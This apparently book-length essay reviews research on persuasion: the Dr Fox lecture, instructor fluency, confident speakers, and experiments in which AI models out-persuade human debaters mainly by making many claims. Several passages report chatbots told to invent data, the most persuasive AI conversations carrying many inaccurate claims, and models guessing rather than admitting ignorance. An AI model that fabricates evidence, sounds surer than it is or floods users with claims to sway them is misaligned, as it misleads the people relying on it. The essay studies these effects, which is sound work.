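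Fifty-five people heard the talk, in groups of 11, 11 and 33. They included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, and educators and administrators taking a graduate course. Most said Fox had organised his material well and used enough examples, and about nine in ten said he had stimulated their thinking. At least one said they had read his publications. According to Armstrong (1980), nobody realised the lecture was nonsense.

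Naftulin and his colleagues concluded that satisfied students may have only the illusion of having learned. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because they had no comparison group and their questions could hardly have exposed the fraud. As one reader commented under *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a forum post about the recording, Fox surely did seem interested in his subject, and nonsense can contain plenty of examples. Nobody asked the audience whether they had understood him, and some of their written comments suggest that they hadn't. One listener called the talk too intellectual, and another complained that Fox had left out the last few phrases that would have tied his ideas together.

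Four decades later, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several samples of students. According to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, they cut the flattering introduction, reversed the wording of the questions, warned students against agreeing with everything, and showed the film to a class that had studied game theory. The students still rated Fox favourably every time, but when asked whether they had learned anything, nearly all said no.

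(The story of Dr Fox has itself spread partly on trust. Mikhail Simkin, who studies how scientists copy citations, wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 article. Of the 48 who replied, five had watched the film. Babad admitted in a footnote that he had once cited it without watching it too.)

Ware and another colleague, Reed Williams, had meanwhile run controlled experiments that varied how expressively an actor lectured and how much he covered. In a 1975 experiment, whose abstract Discover magazine reprinted, 207 students rated a lecture and then took a 26-item test. Students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was dull, but content made no difference to their ratings when it was lively. Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* quotes a similar result from a 1976 experiment in which some students knew beforehand that they would be tested. Students who saw the lively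 lectures in the 1975 experiment also did better on the test, a result that retellings of the Fox story tend to leave out. Good delivery can help people learn, but it also makes it harder for them to notice when a lecture has little content.

### Fluent lecturers and the feeling of having learned

Peer and Babad's students could tell that they had learned nothing from an hour of nonsense, but it is harder to judge how much one has learned from a lecture that makes sense. For *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues made two short videos in which an instructor gave the same explanation of why calico cats are nearly always female. In one, she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke without notes. In the other, she slumped, looked away and read haltingly.

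Students who watched the fluent version expected to remember nearly half of it a few minutes later, and those who watched the halting version expected to remember about a quarter. Both groups remembered about a quarter. "Fluency" can mean how easily someone speaks or how easily a listener takes the speech in, and students seem to have mistaken the second for learning. They also rated the fluent instructor as better prepared and more effective. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 22-minute lecture in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*. Fluent delivery again raised students' opinion of the instructor and of their own learning much more than it raised their scores.

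In a second experiment with the short videos, students received a written script of the explanation to study. The illusion changed how much students thought they knew, but those who had seen the fluent instructor didn't study the script for noticeably less time than the others.

This is more relevant to chatbots than the Fox lecture is, because most chatbot answers have real content. A person who reads a clear explanation of compound interest may mistakenly think they could work out a mortgage, even if every sentence in the explanation was true.

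### Quick thinking and charisma

William von Hippel and his colleagues noticed that charismatic leaders and musicians often think quickly, and suspected that this quickness accounts for part of charisma. They tested the idea on 417 people in two studies, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*. Participants answered 30 easy questions, such as naming a precious gem, as fast as they could. In the second study they also had to find a dot or identify a pattern quickly. Their friends rated how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were.

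Friends gave higher ratings to the faster participants, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence and personality. Speed mattered more than IQ, though von Hippel had expected the reverse. He suggested that quickly considering many possible replies may be more useful in company than knowing the right answer. Speed did not predict other social skills, such as handling conflict or reading people's feelings.

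The finding is a correlation, and because the friends had known the participants for some time, it is weak evidence of how a stranger sounds in the first five minutes. "Charismatic" also has a much milder meaning here than it did for Weber, who applied it to prophets whose followers were prepared to give up their property.

A chatbot can answer almost any question within seconds. In a person, that speed would suggest an extraordinary mind, but a chatbot's speed depends mainly on the hardware, the length of the reply and how much reasoning the developers let it do first. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer often take longest on the hardest problems, partly because the extra reasoning makes them more accurate. A user who treats a pause as a sign of doubt, as one would with a person, may therefore distrust an answer that the extra time has made more reliable.

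### Confident speakers before and after a mistake

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of trusting whoever sounds most confident. The habit can be sensible, as the arithmetic about the passer-by showed, so experimenters have tested whether people drop it once they learn that a speaker's confidence is unfounded.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested how a witness's confidence and mistakes affect credibility. According to *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and either made a mistake about when a thief had left a room or didn't. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when there was no mistake, but less credible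 when there was. An unsure prosecution witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a certain witness who made none.

In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who gave contradictory accounts of a car accident. They believed the confident witness at first, but preferred the less confident one after learning that both had misremembered something else about that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later argued that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about the particular speaker. After that, they look at calibration, the match between how sure the speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right.

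But other experimenters had found that people exposed as overconfident kept their standing. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, thought the difference might depend on how the speaker had shown confidence. They asked 444 people to choose a partner for a task of guessing emotions from photographs, with a chance to win money. In one condition, a candidate wrote that he had done better than the vast majority in the practice round, while his rival expected to have scored below average. In the other, the candidates appeared in a video of about 30 seconds and said nothing about the task. One sprawled with his arms across the neighbouring chairs and talked in a firm voice about where he came from, while the other hunched forward and spoke timidly. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average.

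| How the confident candidate showed it | Chose him before seeing the scores | Chose him afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In words | 68% | 40% |
| By posture and voice | 69% | 67% |

A repeat with 201 people gave much the same result. The sprawling candidate had made no claim about his score, so nobody could say the score proved him wrong. Tenney and colleagues call this plausible deniability. In a later experiment, they removed it by making clear that a candidate's manner referred to his performance, and he then lost credibility too.

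People may also never find out that a speaker was wrong. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, paid 184 people according to how well they guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. For each guess, participants received an estimate from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers were 95% sure on average and others 30%, and the inaccurate ones were off by 20 to 40 pounds. When participants saw the true weight after each guess, they rated the confident but inaccurate adviser low on credibility.

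In a second study, Sah and colleagues either withheld the true weights or charged for information about the adviser's record. Confident advisers then kept their influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident the adviser was, the less interested people were in buying that information.

Chatbot users are often in that second position. If a program the chatbot wrote crashes, the user sees the mistake without effort, but to check a legal opinion or a summary of a long report, they have to do much of the work they had hoped to avoid. Most chatbot replies also state the answer without giving a figure for confidence. In Tenney's terms, such a reply falls somewhere between a boast and a posture, because a user can show that the statement was false, but the chatbot never said how sure it was.

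### When obscurity passes for depth

The persuasive speakers discussed so far have been easy to follow, but gurus sometimes persuade people while being hard to understand. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber tried to explain why readers of admired but obscure thinkers "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

Sperber starts from ordinary conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker has something worth saying and work to find out what it is. They soon give up on an incomprehensible stranger on a bus, but when they already trust a speaker's wisdom, it seems more likely that the fault is their own and that great effort will bring a great reward, so they take the difficulty as evidence of depth. Readers who have spent months on a text usually find something in it, often something they supplied themselves, and they have reason to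 defend the time spent. Others take their devotion as a further sign that the guru is worth the trouble, so admiration can grow even if no one in the group has understood much.

The experimental evidence that obscurity impresses readers is mixed. Armstrong, who took Dr Fox as his starting point, found that management professors thought research more competent when the passage describing it was harder to read. But Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, replaced simple words with longer ones in several texts, and readers thought the writers less intelligent, whatever they had expected of the text. Perhaps obscurity impresses people only when they can attribute it to difficult ideas, and long words in an ordinary essay are too obviously padding.

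Some people find depth in sentences that nobody meant anything by. In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) collected sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" from websites that randomly combine fashionable spiritual words into grammatical sentences. In the first study, 280 students rated the profundity of ten such sentences from 1 to 5. The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and about a quarter of the students gave an average of 3 or more. People who reasoned more carefully on other tests gave lower ratings, and believers in the paranormal gave higher ones. Four of the five points on the scale meant a sentence was at least somewhat profound, which may have encouraged polite answers.

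People's judgments of nonsense also depend on who they think said it. In *The Einstein Effect Provides Global Evidence for Scientific Source Credibility Effects and the Influence of Religiosity*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed similarly meaningless passages to 10,195 people in 24 countries. They credited one passage to a scientist and another to a spiritual guru, and varied which passage went with which source. About 76% of people rated the scientist's passage at or above the middle of a credibility scale, against 55% for the guru's. The gap was smaller among religious people, but the scientist's passage scored higher at every level of religiosity.

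This is more reasonable than it seems. Most people can't follow a real abstract in particle physics either, and they are right to suppose that it means something. Their rule for deciding whom to trust is fair, but they can't check whether it holds in a particular case. Lee and colleagues found that people also give invented predictions more credence when they are labeled "AI". But nobody seems to have added a chatbot to Hoogeveen's design, alongside the scientist and the guru.

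### The *Xeno Sutra*

A language model can produce text that is much harder to dismiss than the blindly shuffled words on Pennycook's websites. *The Xeno Sutra* (Shanahan, Das and Thurman, 2025) contains a mock Buddhist scripture written by o3, the OpenAI model that played the persuasion game described earlier, and a long, serious commentary on it. Murray Shanahan is an AI researcher, and Robert Thurman is a scholar of Buddhism.

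Shanahan got the text partway through a conversation of about 13,700 words on consciousness and mysticism. He had asked the model to play the being it wanted to become, and to imagine meeting Maitreya, the Buddha of the future. Then he asked it to recite a sutra that was "barely legible" and so strange that no living human could fully understand it. The model produced four versions, and he chose one for its striking imagery and apparent depth.

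In one of the sutra's twelve verses, a corridor folds into itself seven times. In another, emptiness speaks in four notes, each containing the others "curled tighter than Planck". The commentary points out that physicists can make no sense of lengths below the Planck scale, so notes curled that tightly could not be told apart. It connects this with the philosopher Nāgārjuna's teaching that nothing exists independently. The same idea returns two verses later, when sparks turn into histories and each history recounts all the others.

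Sperber's account fits how this text came about. The prompt asked for obscurity, a person picked the most impressive of four attempts, and learned readers then put in the effort that obscure texts require. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the sutra a fictional product of role play and note that fractures, mirrors and echoes turn up constantly when people talk to chatbots about spiritual matters. They also suggest that such a text gains meaning according to the depth of the commentary it attracts, but by that standard a clever enough commentator could make almost any text meaningful.

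Still, the sutra differs from "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" because the model had learned from Buddhist scriptures and centuries of commentary on them, and the idea that each part contains the whole runs consistently through several verses. If a human poet had written it, few critics would call that consistency an accident. To separate what is in the text from what its readers add, researchers could give commentators the three rejected versions, some random strings and a minor sutra by a human author, without revealing where each came from, and see which they could tell apart.

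Chatbots can write obscurely when someone asks them to, but in everyday use their persuasive advantage is that they are easy to understand.

### How people read a chatbot's confidence

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to a chatbot's answers, or to a user's trust in them. Researchers often sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and average the mismatch:

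calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |proportion right − average confidence|

If a user is 90% confident in 60 out of 100 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 20 are right, then the user's confidence is too high in both groups. It is 15 percentage points too high in the first, where 75% of the answers are right, and 10 points too high in the second, where 50% are right. The average error, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points.

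In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models with the models' default explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy. They also trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer, even though answers with longer explanations were no more likely to be right.

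A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the users could. Little of this information came through in the models' explanations. When the researchers had the explanations rewritten so that doubtful answers sounded doubtful, users' estimates came closer to the truth. These models are now old, and current ones are right far more often. That by itself would make users' trust more deserved, but it does not help users pick out the remaining errors.

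Wording can also make people rely less on an AI's answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers.

Preference training may lead developers to make chatbots too assertive. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found that people who rated chatbot replies noticed fewer factual errors when the reply was assertive. They also found early signs that training on such ratings makes a model more assertive. The raters' reliance on the confidence heuristic may therefore affect the replies that every later user receives.

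Ordinary tests of knowledge encourage guessing as well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance *p* of being right then does better on average by guessing. They propose taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a threshold stated in the instructions. The average gain from answering becomes

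*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure should decline to answer.

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra, set to maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly and admitted that it didn't know the rest. That percentage is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not of all the questions. If a model got 80 questions out of 100 right and guessed on 59% of the other 20, about 12 of its answers would be wrong. The firm had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so language models don't have to guess. But a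 user can't tell from the style of one smooth, definite paragraph whether the model that wrote it often guesses.

### Whether sounding sure changes minds

People trust confident chatbots more, but that alone doesn't show that confidence makes chatbots persuasive. The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, which Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues first posted in 2025. In their experiment, 1,242 people took an online quiz for money while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model from 2024) or a human who could earn a bonus by succeeding. The persuader argued for the correct answer to some questions and for a wrong one to others.

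People chose the answer that Claude argued for about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the human persuaders. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, people scored about 12 percentage points higher when Claude argued for right answers and about 15 points lower when it argued for wrong ones. In a second experiment, DeepSeek's V3 model beat the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers. The human persuaders were about as persuasive throughout the quiz, but the models' advantage shrank as it went on, perhaps because people were getting used to the models' manner.

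The researchers compared the wording of the messages and found that the models expressed more conviction than the humans did, which they suggest explains part of the models' advantage. That is plausible, particularly for a quiz, because a person who doesn't know the answer and can't look it up has little to go on except how sure the other party seems. Sah's participants were in a similar position when they guessed weights. But the models' messages also differed from the humans' in other ways, such as length, and nobody varied conviction while holding the rest constant. In a political experiment from 2026, AI used fewer emphatic words than its human rivals and still persuaded more.

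Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, deliberately varied a chatbot's manner. They had 360 people each chat for three minutes with one of eight versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o collecting for an invented wildlife charity. The versions covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The authoritative versions were told to make statements, avoid "I" and not hedge, while the submissive ones were told to ask questions and sound apologetic. All eight were told to make up realistic data and stories. Each participant then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give.

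Donations did not differ reliably among the eight versions, and an authoritative manner explained only about 0.05% of the variation in donations. Manner did affect what people thought of the chatbot. They found the rational versions more competent than the emotional ones, and the pessimistic versions less competent and less trustworthy than the optimistic ones. Yet they gave, if anything, slightly more when the chatbot was pessimistic, perhaps because pessimism about animals made them feel that the animals needed the money. People who trusted the chatbot more also gave more, but that could be because people who were already inclined to help thought better of it.

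This is weak evidence that sounding authoritative doesn't work, because the study tested it poorly. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% could tell whether their chatbot was meant to be authoritative or submissive. Fewer than a quarter could tell for the versions that were both optimistic and submissive. In an analysis of the chatbots' language, the two styles differed clearly in how often they used "I" and similar words, but hardly at all in expressions of certainty. A cheerful chatbot may sound confident however much it apologises. People who are asked to give to charity also have little reason to care whether the speaker knows more than they do, and confidence might matter more on a factual question.

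### What text leaves out and voices put back

Much of what made Dr Fox and the fluent lecturer convincing disappears in text. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can't see posture or eye contact, or notice a stammer or a blush. They can still see definite wording, a tidy layout, correct spelling and length. Human writers need some knowledge, or at least some work, to produce these. A muddled paragraph often means that a human writer is out of their depth, but chatbots write tidy paragraphs about everything.

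A voice restores some of the cues that listeners use to judge confidence. *How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2020) found that speakers who were trying to persuade talked more loudly and varied their volume more, and that this worked because it made them sound confident. It did not make them seem less sincere to listeners.

Synthetic voices can now sound dominant and trustworthy too. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge short recordings of real people, AI copies of particular people's voices, and AI voices not modelled on anyone in particular. Listeners took the copies for human 58% of the time, compared with 62% for the real people. They rated both kinds of AI voice as more dominant than the human ones, and some as more trustworthy. The listeners were judging strangers from brief clips, and nobody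 was trying to change their minds, so the study shows only that AI voices can have qualities that might help them persuade.

Developers can also add signs of doubt. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that telephoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings, and its "um"s and "mm-hmm"s made it sound human. An "um" from Smith and Clark's students meant they were still searching for the answer, but designers may add one to a synthetic voice only to make the call sound natural.

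## Persuasion by the number of claims

Pauses, posture and voice affect how people judge a speaker, but speakers can also persuade people by making many claims. Human speakers did this long before chatbots existed, and it is the explanation for chatbots' persuasiveness with the strongest experimental support.

### The Gish gallop

Duane Gish was an American creationist who travelled the country debating evolution with biologists. Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist, ran the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution. She advised biologists not to debate Gish. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Scott (1994) called his method the "Gish Gallop", in which the creationist talks for 45 minutes or an hour and makes more mistaken claims than any opponent could correct in the time available.

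The method works because a false claim is quicker to make than to correct. A creationist can say in one sentence that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould admitted the fossil record doesn't support gradual evolution. A biologist then has to explain that Gould was writing about how fast species change and never doubted that they do, and that one famous scientist's opinion wouldn't settle the question anyway. If a claim takes ten seconds to make and a minute to answer, someone who speaks for 45 minutes makes 270 claims, and a full reply would take four and a half hours. If the biologist answers only a few of them, even well, the audience is still left wondering about the rest.

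American school debaters use a similar tactic called spreading. They talk as fast as they can, because judges penalise a team that leaves an argument unanswered.

Scott's evidence came from years of watching debates that were poor tests of persuasion. Churches often hosted them and brought in supporters by bus, so the people who congratulated the creationist afterwards may already have agreed with him. She proposed giving each speaker ten minutes on one narrow topic, followed by a five-minute rebuttal and a two-minute reply. Gish's employer, the Institute for Creation Research, always refused to debate on those terms, which suggests that it thought the long format helped its side.

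The term has since spread to politics. A 2024 opinion article in Scientific American applied it to Donald Trump's debate with Joe Biden that June. Scott's later definition covers true claims as well as false ones. NCSE quotes her as saying in 2023 that a galloper spews out "a ton of information, accurate or not", which the opponent has no time to refute. A chatbot could do that with only true claims. But a chatbot conversation usually has no opponent, so the user has to do any refuting.

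### Nine arguments or three

Psychologists have tested whether extra arguments persuade people even when there is no opponent to leave them unanswered. In 1984 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo compared messages containing nine arguments with messages containing three. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) reports that people who were apparently relying on mental shortcuts agreed more with the nine-argument messages. They seem to have assumed that a long case must be strong.

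*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) fits this into a theory with two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments. On the peripheral route, they lack the motivation or ability to do so and rely on a cue, such as an attractive speaker, an expert source or the number of arguments. The theory predicts that opinions changed by a cue will fade sooner and be easier to change with opposing arguments.

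Other experiments complicate the idea that quantity is only a cue. Chaiken (1980) found that extra arguments persuaded people who cared about the issue, while people who didn't care went by how likeable the speaker was. Those who cared presumably read the additional arguments carefully and found them good. In *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987), students read either three or nine arguments. Some had a vote on their own final examination questions and others did not, but the number of arguments made no difference to either group. The researchers suspected that any mention of an examination had made everyone read carefully.

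In experiments like these, people read a message the researchers had written in advance, whereas a chatbot can keep producing new arguments for as long as the user keeps typing.

### Facts against stories

The British experiments that found little benefit from tailoring also compared ways of arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with their 76,977 participants, and randomly gave the model one of eight instructions in each conversation. One instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories, to point out that other people agreed, to fit the argument to the listener's moral values (moral reframing), or to draw out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing). The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible.

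The information instruction, which asked for facts, worked best. It moved opinion by 10.60 percentage points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the plain instruction. The next best instruction beat the plain one by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction, although deep canvassing has worked well when people use it to talk to voters at their doors.

The researchers then measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims that a persuader makes in one conversation. GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims in all, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

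To get that figure, the researchers averaged the number of claims and the opinions for each instruction, then fitted a line through those averages. They assigned the instructions at random, so they could be confident the instructions caused the differences in persuasion. But telling a model to use evidence changes more than its number of claims, and nobody varied that number by itself. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain.

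### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained some of the models to persuade. In the method that worked best, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 versions of each reply and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that was far larger and more expensive to run.

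Model size mattered less. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.50 points because of changes in their later training.

The number of claims can't explain all of this. In the Llama models, picking the best draft added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims account for about 0.35 points. The second model must also have picked replies that were better in some other way, perhaps with more relevant claims.

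Models that made more claims tended to get a larger share of them wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer and more persuasive of the two GPT-4o versions, it rated 62% as accurate under the information instruction and 78% under the others. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

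The false claims were probably not what made these models persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it persuaded people no better than before. The increase was small, so this was a mild test. The models may have made false claims because they ran out of true ones, as could happen by the twenty-fifth fact about rail fares.

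### AI against debaters and canvassers

These experiments had no human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited several groups, most of them chosen for skill or experience. They began with ordinary members of an online panel, then ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and took roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The last group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

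The debaters chose the policy issues, and the researchers paid them to spend about eight hours preparing. All the groups except the ordinary panel members competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were told to use information. The conversations were in text and typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

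| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI beat every human group, and no individual did better than the AI's average. The best human estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, while 24% to 34% did so in the human groups.

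The coaching was thorough. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted someone's opinion. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more claims. Their effect rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment each time, the gap shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table's smaller lead over the uncoached debaters comes from an average across three experiments.)

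### Slowing the AI down

Debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a throttled AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its effect on opinion was 4.2 points smaller, which made it about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

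Participants rated the throttled AI about 12 points lower out of 100 than the fast version, both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much. But they found the throttled AI more human.

The debaters' tie with the AI suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The AI made about 12, so the debaters persuaded more per claim. They may have chosen better claims, or a human manner may have helped.

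Even so, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across the 13 groups and versions of AI in the first two experiments. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI no longer had a clear advantage over people. In the analysis that included the throttled AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive, though that difference could be due to chance.

The chat program's rules also kept the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or starting to type while they waited for a reply, and the canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces. Speech would limit the AI too, because reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes. These experiments involved no speech, so they don't show how much of the AI's lead would remain in a spoken conversation.

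### Whether each extra claim adds less

The 2025 figure of 0.30 points per claim gives a prediction for the throttled AI. Losing 25 claims should have cost

(37 − 12) × 0.30 = 7.5 points

but the loss was only 4.2. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The lowest value in the 2025 study's 95% interval, 0.23 points per claim, still predicts a loss of 5.75 points, and the 2026 interval for the loss stops at 5.5.

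It fits better if each extra claim adds less than the one before. Suppose that persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims:

effect = a + b × ln(number of claims)

Going from 12 claims to 37 multiplies the number by about 3.1, which has a natural logarithm of about 1.13. If that increase adds 4.2 points, b must be about 3.7, so each doubling of the number of claims adds about 2.6 points. On this curve, the 13th claim adds 0.30 points and the 37th adds only 0.10.

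The close match between the 13th claim and the 2025 figure is partly luck. Conversations in the 2025 experiments averaged only 5.6 claims, and on the same curve the sixth claim would add nearly 0.7 points. Two measurements also can't establish the shape of a curve. The studies used different models and sets of issues, and their fact-checking programs may have counted claims differently.

Throttling also changed more than the number of claims. Short, slow messages give people more time to think of objections, which may account for some of the 4.2 points. But the throttled AI may also have been more persuasive because it seemed more human, which would hide some of the loss. An AI limited to 55 words presumably keeps its strongest claims. If so, the 25 missing claims were weaker than the 12 that remained, and the curve flattens because later claims are worse, not because people tire of hearing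 them.

### Donations to charity

Changing someone's answer on a survey is easier than getting them to give money. Earlier work had suggested that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act politically. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

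The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more. Participants rated the AI higher on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about, including appeals to emotion. Because the AI scored higher on all of them, the ratings probably reflect a good opinion of its case in general and are weak evidence of which techniques it used.

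The advantage is impressive, but the stakes were small. The participants had only just received the pound, and they could decide in private. A doorstep canvasser usually asks for a regular payment from someone's own bank account, and the person may give partly because refusing face to face is awkward.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. From the three experiments on political opinions, 2,782 people answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation decision, about four and a half months after the first.

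In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The later follow-up found about 14%. The two studies don't give a proper decay curve, but they suggest that most of a single conversation's effect is gone within a year. The effect's importance outside an experiment therefore depends on how often people have such conversations. These experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

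A lasting shift of 1.9 points is still useful to a campaign in a close election. Its persistence also makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for ten months.

### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations for why persuaders who make more claims do better.

Each claim a speaker makes may persuade the listener a little more. Someone who hears that a rail scheme would cut journey times, create jobs and reduce traffic has three reasons to support it instead of one. If this is right, opinions should shift gradually during a conversation, and removing any one claim should make the conversation slightly less persuasive.

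Alternatively, only one claim may matter to each person, and a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to hit on it. If each claim has an independent chance *q* of being the one, the chance that at least one of *n* claims succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 10%, at least one claim succeeds with 72% of people who hear 12 claims and 98% of people who hear 37. This would explain why later claims add less, since most people have already heard one that matters to them. The throttled AI kept about 70% of the full AI's effect, close to the 73% that these figures predict. The match is weak support, because nobody has measured *q* and 10% is a value that happens to fit.

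If this second explanation is right, some people should change their minds abruptly and others should barely change them. Tailoring should also help a great deal, because a persuader who knew which claim mattered to a particular person could make only that claim. Tailoring hardly helped in the 2025 experiments, but the models may have been bad at guessing the right claim from someone's age, party and stated reasons.

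The last possibility is that the number of claims is itself a cue, as Petty and Cacioppo thought. People notice that the other side has a lot to say and conclude that its case must be strong. If so, padding should work nearly as well as good arguments, particularly on people who aren't paying much attention. The effect should also fade quickly, yet AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. This is some evidence against the explanation, but the estimates are imprecise, and the human persuaders could have kept as much as a quarter of their effect.

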